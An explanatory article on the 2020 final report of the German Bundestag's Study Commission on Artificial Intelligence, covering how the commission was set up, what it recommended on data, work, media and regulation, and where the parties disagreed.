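# The 2020 Final Report of the German Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence

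## What is the report, and how was it made?

The final report of the Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a document of about 800 pages on AI and what German politics should do about it. The commission was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, made up of nineteen members of parliament and nineteen outside experts. It wrote the report between September 2018 and October 2020. The report covers AI in business, government, health, work and education, transport and the media, with recommendations for each field. The Bundestag published it as Drucksache (numbered parliamentary paper) 19/23700.

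### The study commission as an institution

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a body that the Bundestag sets up to prepare decisions on a subject too broad for its ordinary committees. Such commissions are based on § 56 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure, which goes back to a parliamentary reform of June 1969. The German constitution does not mention them. In the Bundestag brochure *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages*, Heyer and Liening (2004) attribute the reform to an imbalance of knowledge between the ministries and parliament. The ministries had grown and acquired their own advisory councils, while critics feared that parliament was coming to rely on opinion polls and interest groups' expertise.

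A study commission differs from a standing committee mainly in its membership. A standing committee, which prepares the Bundestag's decisions in one policy field for a whole legislative term, consists only of members of parliament. A study commission also includes experts as full members, who can vote, propose motions and add a dissenting opinion to the report. Heyer and Liening list two exceptions to this equal status: experts may join the commission's official trips only in specially justified cases, and they may not chair a meeting, because the person chairing exercises the Bundestag president's legal authority over the premises. Daniela Kolbe, a member of parliament for the Social Democrats (SPD), chaired the AI commission.

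The parliamentary groups, each made up of the members of one party or of allied parties, nominate the experts, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. According to Heyer and Liening, the groups try to find people whose outlook supports their own position, although the experts usually feel less bound by a party line than the politicians do. The rules recommend no more than nine experts, but the groups can agree on a higher number and regularly have. In the years before 2004, a typical commission had 22 to 26 members in all, so the AI commission, with 38, was large. Most commissions have had at least as many politicians as experts, which keeps the experts from outvoting the politicians.

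A study commission cannot pass or amend laws. It must give the Bundestag a report early enough for a debate before the term ends, but its recommendations bind neither parliament nor government. In the 2018 debate on setting up the AI commission, the independent member Mario Mieruch said that experts from an earlier commission on the internet and digital society still complained that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions (*Plenarprotokoll 19/42*, 2018). He did not give a count of the proposals.

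### From the motion to the handover

In May 2018 the two groups in the governing coalition, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the SPD, agreed to propose a commission on AI (CSU-Landesgruppe, 2018). They wanted Germany to lead in AI innovation, and they asked the commission to examine both the technology's potential and the challenges it would bring.

Sources differ on which day the Bundestag created the commission. The English executive summary of the report, from the Bundestag (2020), gives 26 June 2018, but the Bundestag's verbatim record puts the vote on Thursday 28 June. A press release from that Thursday, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), agrees with the record. 26 June is probably the date of the printed motion, because the next paper in the numbered series has that date. That paper, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission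 „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), proposed a second commission, on vocational training.

The CDU/CSU, the SPD, the liberal FDP and the Left had signed the AI motion, and the other two groups, the Greens and the right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD), also voted for it. Just before the vote, a Green amendment failed despite support from the Left, the AfD and one FDP member. René Röspel, who became the SPD's spokesman on the commission, warned in the debate that two years was very little time for such a broad subject.

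The commission had a broad mandate. According to the Bundestag's summary, its members were to agree on a common understanding of the technology, investigate its present and future effects on different areas of society, and jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers. The commission's full name included "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential" after "Artificial Intelligence". Meanwhile, the federal government was updating its AI strategy, a separate Data Ethics Commission was advising the government, and the European Commission published a White Paper on AI.

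The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). It then split its work among six project groups, each responsible for one field of use. The full commission and the project groups met 94 times in total, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled a reading edition of the report for trade unionists. Lothar Schröder, a former board member of the service-sector union ver.di, was one of the commission's experts. The two selected passages according to union interests and, by their own account, Schröder's personal preferences, but they reprint the passages unaltered and with page numbers.

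The project groups worked in phases and published preliminary summaries before the report was complete. The summary on business, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), describes the discussion as of 18 December 2019. The groups on work, mobility and media finished their summaries on 7 September 2020, and the commission released all three on 25 September, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). Röspel chaired the group on work, which also dealt with education and research.

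The Covid-19 pandemic began between the two rounds of summaries. The project groups moved to video conferences and digital platforms, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. The commission dropped its planned focus groups and cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland. Because of the pandemic, it also added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to the general part of the report. In spring 2020 it opened a digital platform where citizens could talk to its members. It had also made the experts' presentations from its meetings available to everyone.

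On 28 September 2020 the members presented their findings in a two-and-a-half-hour livestream, and viewers could send in questions. The Bundestag's programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), gave most of the time to the experts, nine of whom sat on three half-hour panels. Six politicians, one from each parliamentary group, then shared half an hour.

It is unclear when the commission voted to adopt the report. Neither the account of the commission's work in the Bundestag's summary nor Schröder and Röspel's foreword gives a date. The summary contains a web link last checked on 13 October, so editing probably continued after the September presentation, but this does not show when the members voted.

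The handover took place on 28 October 2020, although the executive summary is dated 27 October and Futurium, a platform of the European Commission, gives that earlier date for the presentation. Captions in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), a set of official photographs, place Kolbe and Schäuble with the report shortly after noon. Politicians from all six groups attended, along with two of the experts, Susanne Dehmel of the digital industry association Bitkom and Stefan Heumann of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The Drucksache also came out on 28 October.

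### How the report is built

The report has three parts. Part A is a short version, and part B explains the commission's mandate and working methods. Nearly all the substance is in part C, which contains the general report (*Mantelbericht*) followed by the reports of the six project groups.

The commission worked in roughly the opposite order. The project groups first studied particular uses of AI, and the members then picked out the questions that had come up in every field and treated them jointly in the general report. It begins by clarifying the term AI. Further chapters take up the quality of data and access to it, discrimination and risk, several areas of law, ethics, the effects of AI on society, ecological sustainability, research, and the control of pandemics. The project groups were free to arrange their own material, and their reports differ a good deal in form:

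- The business group set out a common objective for 2030 and looked at start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, and large corporations separately. It assessed the strengths and weaknesses of German research and of selected sectors, among them manufacturing, commerce, finance and agriculture.
- The group on government divided again into three working groups. They dealt with public administration, with smart cities and open data, and with security, which took in policing, defence and the protection of IT systems.
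- In health, the report runs from early diagnosis and personalised therapy to nursing care. It then turns to the availability of data, to liability and to the approval of medical products, and puts ten selected recommendations at the front.
- The group on work, education and research had the most mixed brief. It examined employment, platform work, new skill requirements and co-determination (the legal right of employees, through works councils, to take part in certain decisions of their employer), and also AI in job centres, schools, universities and laboratories.
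- The mobility group went through road, rail, air and water transport in turn, for passengers as well as freight, and added chapters on competition and urban development.
- The media group covered print, music, film and games, the markets of the large platforms, and specific problems such as deepfakes, social bots and political microtargeting. Its last part concerns regulation, including hate speech and upload filters.

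The members added 71 dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*) and 6 replies to the text, or roughly one dissent for every eleven of its about 800 pages. A dissenting opinion is a signed statement by members who reject or qualify a passage. For example, a footnote to the heading of the data chapter in the Bundestag's summary cites a dissent against that chapter and against the legal recommendations in the general report. Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament and six experts signed it. The footnote attributes the dissent to the CDU/CSU group, although the experts did not belong to that group. In this case the experts sided with the politicians, which broadly fits Heyer and Liening's account of nominations. The CDU/CSU was the largest group in parliament and part of the government, so dissents did not come only from the opposition.

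Not all 38 members supported every recommendation in the main text. Citing a recommendation as the commission's common view requires checking whether a dissent applies to its chapter.

### What the report means by AI

The commission chose to describe AI rather than define it, because its members found the term awkward, emotionally charged and liable to raise exaggerated hopes and fears. The general report, as reprinted by Schröder and Röspel, describes AI systems as intelligent systems that humans design from hardware or software components to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world. These systems take in data, analyse it and respond with behaviour suited to the task (p. 48). Because the description itself uses the word "intelligent", it would not help much in deciding whether a program counts as AI.

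The account of learning systems is more useful. Human designers supply only the initial configuration, and the system then uses data to learn how to perform its task, continually adjusting how it works (pp. 48–49). The general report adds that people often find the resulting behaviour hard to follow. In the rest of the text, "AI system" means "learning system" (p. 50). Taken literally, the requirement of continual adjustment would exclude products that their makers train once and then leave fixed, though nothing suggests that the commission intended this.

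The commission also limited its scope by concentrating on "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistic within the next few years. In the 2018 debate, Röspel had cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU had answered that the full quotation reads "the best or the worst". The report sets this question aside on p. 50. It states that no existing AI system comes anywhere near human abilities, that scientists dispute how near such systems could ever come, and that such a development is very unlikely in the short or medium term.

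The statement about existing systems was about AI in 2020 and is no longer true. The forecast is harder to judge because the sentence doesn't specify how many years "medium term" covers. The restriction was practical because the commission's project groups had to advise on hospitals, tax offices and factories as they were, and AI was still uncommon there. Only 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020, according to the work group's preliminary summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020).

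The restriction also fits the way the commission understood technological change. The Bundestag's summary calls AI "the next stage of digitisation", and the SPD's members used the phrase as the headline of their press release on the day of the handover, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2020). The summary also describes AI systems as a powerful tool, "but ultimately just a tool". The general report's chapter on ethics warns readers not to expect from a machine's "learning" or "judging" what they would expect from a person's, and it reserves responsibility for humans.

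## What did the report recommend?

Mario Brandenburg, who sat on the commission for the FDP, said in the plenary debate that the report contained more than 230 proposals (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2020). The Bundestag's executive summary presents a selection of these in 43 short entries under seven headings, and several entries combine more than one proposal. A few entries propose changing a particular law or creating a particular body, but many others only call on the government to promote, strengthen or examine something, without giving an amount or deadline.

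### Guiding ideas

The commission took human-centred AI as its model, meaning that AI applications should above all serve human well-being and dignity, benefit society, and leave people in control of how they live and act. The members also argued that this would help European business. People who keep this control will trust AI, their trust will bring acceptance and commercial success, and that success will establish "AI made in Europe", so that AI built on other values does not shape European society. The argument only works if European products are good as well as trustworthy, as the project group on business recognised. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the group wrote that an ethical pioneer without technical ability, robust infrastructure and business models that can grow has little prospect of success (p. 119).

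The commission drew on an earlier analysis of 84 AI ethics documents for its ethical principles (pp. 81–82). Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, but dignity in only 13 and solidarity in 6. The commission adopted the general framework and selected eight principles, including autonomy, responsibility and freedom from discrimination. It gave dignity more weight than the 84 documents did. In the report's summary, dignity is the standard for all AI policy because both the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect it.

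The other guiding idea was a European approach. The members thought Germany had little chance of shaping AI on its own, so they called for common European efforts on computing capacity, research, data policy and regulation. Because the Bundestag cannot enact uniform European rules, these recommendations were in effect positions for Germany to argue for in Brussels.

### Data and research

Learning systems need data, and the commission wanted to make more of it available without weakening the principles of data protection. It identified competition law as one obstacle. Smaller firms could pool their data to reduce the advantage that large, data-rich companies have in AI, but according to the general report, such plans often fail because the firms might break competition law by cooperating (pp. 71–72). The commission therefore recommended trust structures for sharing non-personal data, and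 the business group wanted the EU to settle the legal questions about pooling urgently (p. 121). Companies would probably need both, since firms that share data safely through a trusted intermediary could still be breaking competition law.

The most detailed proposal on data concerns medicine. In its preliminary findings, the health group saw great potential in image recognition for detecting cancer early (Bundestag, *Projektgruppe „KI und Gesundheit“*, 2019). Developers of such systems need patients' data. Under the group's plan, patients could choose to release their data for research, decide how much to release, and withdraw their permission later. Decentralised trust offices would anonymise or pseudonymise the data, and a national register or a group of registers would then manage the data and give researchers access (p. 245).

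Pseudonymisation replaces a person's name with a code that can be linked back to the person. Anonymisation removes that link, and the health group explained why it would often not be enough. Genetic data, or many kinds of data combined, can still identify an individual. Patients may also want to hear of a finding that concerns them, and researchers can tell them only if someone can re-identify them (p. 267). The group acknowledged that releasing genetic data can also affect the rights of relatives, which one patient's consent does not resolve. Withdrawing consent can stop further use of the data, but it does not undo the training of a system already trained on the data.

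The plan would also require harmonised laws and more hospital spending on information technology. Sixteen state data protection laws, sixteen state hospital laws and several federal rules applied to medical data (p. 265), and the group wanted a joint working group of the federal government and the states to harmonise them. German hospitals spent only about 1.5 to 1.7 percent of their budgets on information technology, against roughly 4 percent in the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland (p. 264), and the group recommended reaching the international level. Based on total hospital spending of €105.7 billion in 2017, that would have cost around €2.5 billion more each year, making it one of the more expensive recommendations in the report.

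The commission wanted to keep the balance that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strikes between privacy and innovation, although its members disagreed about data minimisation, the principle of processing no more personal data than a purpose requires. It recommended codes of conduct and certification to clarify how the regulation applies to AI. The authorities would evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years, and parliament would replace them with law if necessary. The commission also proposed examining whether deliberately tracing anonymised data back to individuals should be a crime, which it was not at the time.

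The commission found that German researchers had an outstanding international reputation in many areas of AI, but that leading German institutions were not very visible abroad, and that pay and working conditions made it hard to attract and keep top researchers. It therefore called for "far more resources" for research, together with other European states, and for European centres built on broad networks of research and industry. It also wanted permanent support for basic research at universities, and simpler procedures and special rules for universities that work with start-ups. The executive summary gives no sum for the extra funding.

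### Sustainability

The commission expected AI to help with climate policy, for example by steering traffic more efficiently and fitting renewable energy into the power grid. It was also concerned about AI's own energy consumption. According to a 2019 magazine article cited in the general report, a single training run of a very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO2 emissions, about five times what a car causes over its lifetime (p. 93). A self-driving car needed around 2,500 watts for computing alone (p. 95). These examples show that AI's energy use and emissions can be high, but not whether AI saves more energy than it uses overall.

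The commission recommended a systematic study of how much CO2 AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and mobility. It also wanted openness about the electricity and resources that AI technologies use over their whole life cycle. It called for more support for efficient data centres, including better use of their waste heat, and for binding rules on sustainable production and the recovery of raw materials (pp. 99–100).

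The commission also proposed considering a "Sustainable AI" brand for applications that use little energy and few resources. The business group made this conditional on concrete criteria for the brand being defined and enforced (p. 120). Without such criteria, buyers could not rely on the brand to identify efficient products.

### Business and work

In a study by the economics ministry, 75 percent of German companies considered AI irrelevant to their business (p. 125). The commission's recommendations addressed both the supply of AI and the demand for it. For start-ups, the commission wanted more funding in the growth phase, easier ways to turn research into companies, and simpler public procurement, so that the state could become an early customer. For small and medium-sized firms, it proposed more advice, AI trainers and data cooperatives. It also wanted the law to allow "regulatory sandboxes",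 in which researchers could test AI in real conditions.

"AI moonshot projects" would direct public money at ambitious goals that benefit society. The business group's examples were seamless simultaneous translation and a longer, healthier life through targeted diagnosis and treatment (p. 136). The general report defends public funding on economic grounds, because it can support a new technology until it becomes profitable and has often done so (p. 91). According to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), a minority in the business group thought that only AI serving the common good deserved funding.

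The group on work found little research on how AI would affect employment. Earlier waves of automation had not caused large net job losses, but the group hesitated to rely on this record because AI might affect cognitive work that had previously been hard to automate (pp. 316–317). It recommended better data and the monitoring of individual industries together with business associations, unions and research institutes, but did not propose slowing automation in general.

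Its proposals on co-determination were more specific. Under existing law, a works council already had a say when an employer introduced technical equipment meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance (p. 332). According to the group, the rules dated from a time when such equipment stayed the same for long periods (p. 327). A learning system can change during use, so an initial agreement may soon be out of date. The group wanted employees' representatives to have an effective say in a system's purpose and configuration, and later in its operation, evaluation and further development, whether or not it processed personal data. They would also gain influence over the workload resulting from the system's use and a right to initiate training (pp. 330–331).

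As evidence of need, the group cited a 2019 survey by the union ver.di. Only 9 percent of participating employee representatives reported full involvement in planning the use of AI, and another 23 percent reported partial involvement. In the same survey, 88 percent wanted stronger rights at the planning stage (p. 327). The involvement figures are more informative than the 88 percent, since works councils can be expected to favour stronger rights for themselves. The group also conceded that co-determination can delay innovation (pp. 359–361). To limit the delay, it suggested that the employer and works council settle recurring questions, such as data protection and access to results, in one framework agreement, so that they would need only a shorter agreement for each application (p. 331).

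The commission wanted humans to keep making personnel decisions. This matched the views of working people, 53 percent of whom would accept autonomous decisions by computers in spell-checking but only 6 percent in the preselection of job applicants (pp. 299–300). The recommendation still seems to allow software that ranks applicants, as long as a person makes the decision.

The commission recommended setting up a separate expert commission on social security in the next parliamentary term. It also wanted a review, based on empirical research, of whether suitable criteria and rules could bring vulnerable platform workers under social security law (p. 319). The work group made no proposal on the future of the social security systems as a whole, because it ran out of time and considered most of the questions not specific to AI (p. 342).

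### Education, media and discrimination

Nearly all the project groups asked for investment in skills. The commission wanted AI teaching to start at school, for girls and boys equally, in science and technology subjects and across disciplines. Teachers would learn to counter differences between girls and boys in knowledge and use of AI, and companies would offer their staff more training. For the general public, the commission proposed an easy-to-use state learning platform on how AI works, which would offer more than a collection of existing courses. The health group also supported such training because doctors who do not understand the methods behind a system could seriously harm patients (p. 270).

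The proposals on the media were narrower and would have restricted some uses of AI by law. The commission wanted legal limits on which data about personal behaviour could be used for political microtargeting, which means choosing the political advertising people see based on their personal data. The limits would apply to advertisers who choose a target group and to platforms whose AI decides who sees an advertisement. Until then, some platforms had only set voluntary rules for themselves.

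The commission recommended that upload filters, which automatically check material users want to publish, should automatically delete or block only content whose distribution has to be prevented in every conceivable context. A quotation, a parody and an insult can contain the same words, and software might not be able to tell them apart. Filters could still sort other material for a human to review. The commission also wanted regulators to oversee the systems already in use.

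Because platforms influence what people read and watch, the media group also wanted content from publishers, public broadcasters and other quality media to remain easy to find on all networks, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020). The commission also recommended a digital tax on platforms' AI-based services, which the CDU/CSU opposed.

The commission called for regular discrimination checks where state agencies use AI in areas that affect fundamental rights, such as access to social benefits. These would cover the machine's result and, separately, the final human decision. Both matter because an official may correct a biased recommendation or add a bias the software did not have. The commission also recommended giving people affected by an AI-based decision enough information to exercise their rights and challenge it.

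### Regulation and liability

The commission favored reviewing the existing rules for each sector and adding requirements where a particular use of AI creates additional risks, rather than passing a single German AI law. It started from the position that AI systems are already subject to law. The general report lists data protection, civil, competition and copyright law, the rules on equal treatment and workplace safety, and special rules for fields such as medical products and road traffic (p. 65). A new general law would have overlapped with many of these. Supervision would stay mainly with the authorities already responsible for each sector, because they know it.

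The members also warned against treating all AI as suspect. To keep regulation proportionate, they wanted to impose requirements only on high-risk applications, with the transparency required depending on how critical the system is in its particular use (p. 64). This leaves open who decides which applications are high-risk, and the members disagreed about whether to sort AI systems into general risk classes in advance. The group on government was stricter about the state's own systems. It wanted to require a risk classification for every system based on machine learning, which would determine how transparent the system had to be (pp. 190–191). The group justified this by the state's special duty of care when it exercises public authority.

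The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020) gives another reason for relying on sector rules and the people who apply them, arguing that AI changes too fast and has too many uses for lawmakers to foresee everything. It calls for parliament to set the basic conditions and enable others to work out the details, such as employers, works councils, unions and standards bodies in the workplace. This approach is flexible, but it gives less protection where such bodies are weak or absent, for instance in a firm without a works council.

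The commission considered the existing liability system fundamentally suited to compensating people for damage caused by AI and saw no urgent need for special rules. It also said that technical standards should make the processes inside AI systems traceable, so that people can prove what happened. An injured person who cannot show that the system caused the injury is unlikely to be compensated. The health group was less confident in the existing rules and recommended identifying possible gaps and uncertainties in medical liability and regulating them where necessary (pp. 248–249).

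The last heading also includes a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although the members disagreed on whether negotiations should aim for one. It also includes using AI to help make public services available around the clock, in several languages and free of charge. How far an authority may use AI for this depends on a legal question that the general report examines in detail.

### An example: automated administrative decisions

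An administrative act is a binding decision by a public authority in an individual case, such as a tax assessment or the approval of a benefit. Three provisions of German law define when an authority may issue such an act fully automatically, covering taxes, social benefits and general administration respectively (p. 76). The general report concludes that a learning system may issue an administrative act on its own only if a law expressly provides for automation and the decision is "bound", meaning that the law prescribes a fixed outcome once certain facts are present (pp. 76–77).

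A hypothetical law might require the authority to pay €100 a month to every family with three children and an income below a set limit. This decision is bound, because only one result is correct once the number of children and the income are known. If the law instead allowed the authority to support families in particular hardship, officials would have to judge what counts as hardship and whether to pay. Two careful officials could then reach different results, both lawfully.

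A learning system is unsuitable for decisions that involve discretion or judgement as long as it remains a black box, because a court could not properly review them. Article 19(4) of the constitution guarantees that people can have a court review any act of the state. When an official has used discretion, the court examines whether the official made the choice properly, rather than simply replacing it with its own. To do this, the court must know the considerations behind the choice, so an authority may use only systems that reveal them. The general report found that older expert systems, which follow fixed rules, could do so, while neural networks and other learning systems so far could not.

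When an authority has no discretion, a court can apply the legal conditions itself and compare the result, so the system's hidden reasoning is less of an obstacle. The group on government still took a stricter view. It saw no possibility at that time of using a system with a learning component for any decision that an authority has to explain and justify, even one without discretion (p. 201). Both statements depended on the technology of 2020. A system that could reliably disclose the considerations behind its decisions would remove the constitutional objection, though the authority would still need a law that permits full automation.

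An authority might try to avoid the problem by having AI recommend a decision and an official sign it. German law did not yet regulate this kind of support. According to the general report, it needs a statutory basis if the use of AI itself places a burden on the person concerned, which could happen if the recommendation restricts the official's freedom to decide (p. 77). The recommendation comes close to being the decision if officials almost always follow it, but not if they study each case and often disagree with the software.

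Nobody knew which of these descriptions fitted German offices, so the group on government recommended studying how AI recommendations affect the people who receive them, especially whether officials contradict them in everyday work and thereby help prevent mistakes (p. 198). It also wanted officials who use such systems for decisions that could cause more than trivial harm to learn how machine learning works and how to interpret its statistical results. The more often the study found officials simply following the software, the stronger the case would be that parliament has to legislate for AI that formally only advises.

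## Where did the commission's members and the parties disagree?

The parties disagreed most about how far the law should restrict AI, and about whose interests should come first when it does. Members recorded their objections in dissenting opinions. When the Bundestag debated the report for an hour on 5 November 2020, several speakers explained their group's objections. All fifteen speakers were politicians, so the experts' objections came up only if a politician repeated them.

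All six parliamentary groups accepted human-centred AI as the guiding idea, but this agreement settled little. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, Marc Jongen of the AfD read out the report's sentence about human well-being and social benefit, asked who would not want that, and said that everything depended on how one defined the benefit.

### Risk classes

The study commission's members could not agree on whether to follow the five-level scheme of risk classes that the federal government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed in 2019. Risk classes are categories fixed in advance that tie the legal duties on an AI system to the harm it could do. The proposed levels ranged from applications that need no special rules to those that the state should ban.

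The SPD wrote a dissent in favour of graded rules, which went further than the main text's proposal to impose requirements only on high-risk applications. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre, who presented the dissent to the Bundestag, said that lawmakers should assess what an application could do to individuals and society before defining the requirements. AI in a self-driving car affects many other road users, and AI that selects news can affect the political order. She wanted several levels because an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon pose very different risks.

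Korkmaz-Emre also responded to the objection that parliament would be legislating too early. She proposed that lawmakers work out the right level of risk gradually, first requiring anyone who uses an algorithmic system to disclose it. The evidence from these disclosures would then support requirements such as accuracy and robustness. Her colleague René Röspel based the same position on the precautionary principle, which allows the state to act against a serious risk before it is fully proven.

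The Left agreed with the SPD on graded rules. Petra Sitte said that risk models already existed for sensitive fields such as health care, finance and public institutions, so parliament had to start making political decisions. She thought the commission should have worked on the question more intensively.

Speaking for the CDU/CSU, Nadine Schön opposed fine distinctions by risk class. She said each system should be judged in its context of use, because AI systems differ and much depends on where people use them. This is a good argument against classifying techniques, since the same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, but it is weaker against the SPD, which also wanted to classify applications.

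The two coalition partners differed over whether to decide a company's duties in advance, by sorting applications into classes, or later, by judging each context. Classes let a company look up its duties before it invests, but lawmakers will sometimes misjudge an application that did not exist when they wrote the list. Judging each context avoids that mistake but leaves companies uncertain in fields that have no rules of their own. Stefan Sauer, also of the CDU/CSU, was more worried that too many rules would weaken German companies' ability to compete and innovate.

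The FDP opposed any regulation in advance. Mario Brandenburg said that AI was not yet common enough in Germany for citizens to form their own judgement, and that people only become competent to judge a technology by using it. He also said that Germany was not leading in many areas of AI, and compared demanding rules from that position to coming last in a race and calling for a speed limit for the others.

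Brandenburg's first reason holds for products that people choose, such as a translation program, but less well for Korkmaz-Emre's road users, who bear the risk of a self-driving car without having bought one. The comparison with a race overlooks the fact that German or European rules would also bind foreign companies selling there. The rules would set Germany back mainly if they cost small firms and start-ups proportionately more than large ones, which is plausible.

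The dispute seems to have been mostly about private companies, since the main text already ties the transparency of the state's own systems to a risk classification. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the project group on government explained that if a system could do more than trivial harm, the authority would have to disclose the data behind it, the kind and quality of the input, and the criteria for quality (p. 205).

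For everyone else, the general report recommended that Germany press for a uniform European strategy on AI risks, which could include certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments (p. 64). It did not choose between the parties' approaches. The EU later adopted risk categories in its AI Act.

### Data minimisation

The main text would keep the GDPR's balance between privacy and innovation, but the CDU/CSU wanted to shift it, according to its dissent on data. Schön told the Bundestag that data policy should move from data minimisation towards "data care" (*Datensorgfalt*), with data pools and trustees to make more data available for AI.

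The argument for this change is that developers of learning systems often cannot tell beforehand which data will be useful, so data minimisation can exclude data that would have improved a system. Data care would focus more on how an organisation handles data and less on how much it holds. Schön said this would still protect personal rights, but she did not describe the duties it would place on companies.

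Korkmaz-Emre replied that the GDPR protects people, not data. She said she was astonished by several dissents that proposed removing data minimisation or purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation generally may not reuse personal data for a purpose unrelated to the original one. She added that other countries had come to respect the regulation and that European AI could not be built by cutting back on data protection.

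She could also have argued that minimisation still protects people when care fails, because nobody can steal or misuse data that a company never collected. The CDU/CSU could have answered that some useful medical systems need very large collections of data, but the GDPR already allows large collections when the purpose requires them. Much depends on how strictly the authorities interpret "requires". The Bundestag could not have removed either principle, because the GDPR is European law.

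The Greens saw less of a conflict between data protection and AI. Anna Christmann wanted large pools of health data and thought European data protection would help make medical AI trustworthy. Danyal Bayaz was more concerned about the state's own outdated data, a problem that changing the GDPR would not have solved. He said economic policymakers were working with insolvency figures more than six months old during the pandemic, and that the latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014.

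### Work, the economy and the common good

The Left dissented from the chapter on work and the economy. Sitte told the Bundestag that her group had repeatedly needed to press for AI to serve the common good. She said the majority had ultimately followed a *Standortlogik*, judging policy by Germany's attractiveness as a place to do business. She expected AI to deepen inequalities of wealth and power if companies used it under the current economic rules. She was hardly surprised that the project groups on work and on the economy had seen the most conflict.

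The business group's text also addresses this concern. In passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the group warned that promoting AI for economic reasons alone would make the principles that hold the community together secondary (p. 139). It also wanted public support for uses of AI that serve social and ecological aims and limit new monopolies (p. 126). Its description of a successful 2030 includes a lower Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for incomes and wealth in Germany (pp. 133–134).

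These are goals, however, and more money for start-ups or better advice for small firms would not by itself make incomes more equal. Sitte's charge therefore fits the group's practical recommendations better than its aims. Falko Mohrs of the SPD defended the group's method. He said its members had described the future they wanted and the one they wanted to avoid, and had then asked how to reach the one they wanted.

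Brandenburg, of the FDP, made the opposite complaint: some members kept expecting AI to solve social problems and fulfil political wishes, although it was only a tool and could not solve problems that humanity had built up over thousands of years. Daniela Kluckert, also of the FDP, said that politicians often raised ethical questions when they were really just reluctant to decide. She proposed that every ministry choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them.

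The SPD based its argument about work on people's fears. Röspel said members of the public usually asked him first whether a machine would take someone's job, and then whether an algorithm would decide about them. He admitted that nobody knew much about how many jobs AI would remove or create, but he did not think the net change mattered most. The SPD's concern was what would happen to ten forklift drivers replaced by robots, even if twenty jobs appeared elsewhere.

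He called for training, support and stronger co-determination, because he believed that employees would trust AI only if they had a part in introducing it. The business group had already agreed that co-determination needed an "update" that would develop the existing balance between employees' rights and property rights (p. 188). The group did not specify how far the balance should move, which probably made the wording easier for both employers' and employees' supporters to accept.

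No speaker argued directly against stronger co-determination, but the record shows applause for Röspel's demand only from the SPD and some members of the Left. Marc Biadacz of the CDU/CSU instead stressed the many new jobs he expected, including jobs for people without a degree. Jongen thought the loss of millions of jobs was unavoidable and wanted tax relief and less bureaucracy for AI start-ups, so that as many new jobs would be created in Germany. Neither explained how people who lost their jobs would move into the new ones.

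Schröder, the trade unionist among the experts, judged the outcome by the demands of his union, ver.di. In his view, the commission had fully met the demand to involve employees as early as possible and partly met the demand for a special data protection law for employees. It had not taken up the demands for state-supported part-time work for training or for whistleblower protection. Schröder had helped to negotiate the text and so had some reason to judge it kindly, which makes the two failures he reported more credible.

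The groups all supported a European approach but also disagreed about what it meant. Peter Felser of the AfD called Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology a catastrophe and wanted European hardware, software and networks. The commission had rejected his group's proposal for a central AI campus, which Jongen described as a German MIT. Sitte doubted that individual German products could compete with the concentration of power in the data economy, so she wanted Europe to regulate the large platforms.

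Sitte had described Chinese AI as an instrument of total political surveillance and American AI as an instrument of total commercial surveillance. Bayaz rejected the idea that Europe stood at an equal distance from China and the United States. He proposed joint projects with the Americans, for instance on speech recognition or cancer, because the two sides shared values such as democracy and human rights.

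### Media and platforms

The CDU/CSU dissented from the chapter that proposes a digital tax on platforms' AI-based services. None of the fifteen speakers in the Bundestag debate mentioned the tax. Supporters of such taxes generally argue that a platform can earn a lot from users in a country where it pays little tax on its profits. Opponents reply that platforms may pass the cost on to their customers, and that a tax in one country invites retaliation and makes an international agreement harder to reach. France had adopted a digital tax in 2019, and the United States had threatened it with tariffs.

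The debate turned to social media because the United States had held its presidential election two days earlier. Christmann said the situation there showed how fragile democracy could be. AI can determine who sees which information or disinformation, and the Greens had written a dissent calling for clear rules on this.

Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU shared her concern but wanted more research first. He read out the warning Twitter had attached to a message in which President Trump accused his opponent of stealing the election, and said nobody knew exactly whether such warnings helped. He said researchers had found out little about online polarisation because the networks did not give them adequate access to data, and that politicians could set the right rules only once they understood how people form opinions online. He was ready to act sooner on automatically written news, which he wanted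 publishers to label.

Durz's approach of gathering evidence before regulating is attractive because a badly designed rule could restrict lawful speech without reducing disinformation. But the platforms control the data, so they could delay regulation by withholding it. A legal right of access for researchers would largely solve this problem, and the report had asked for better access.

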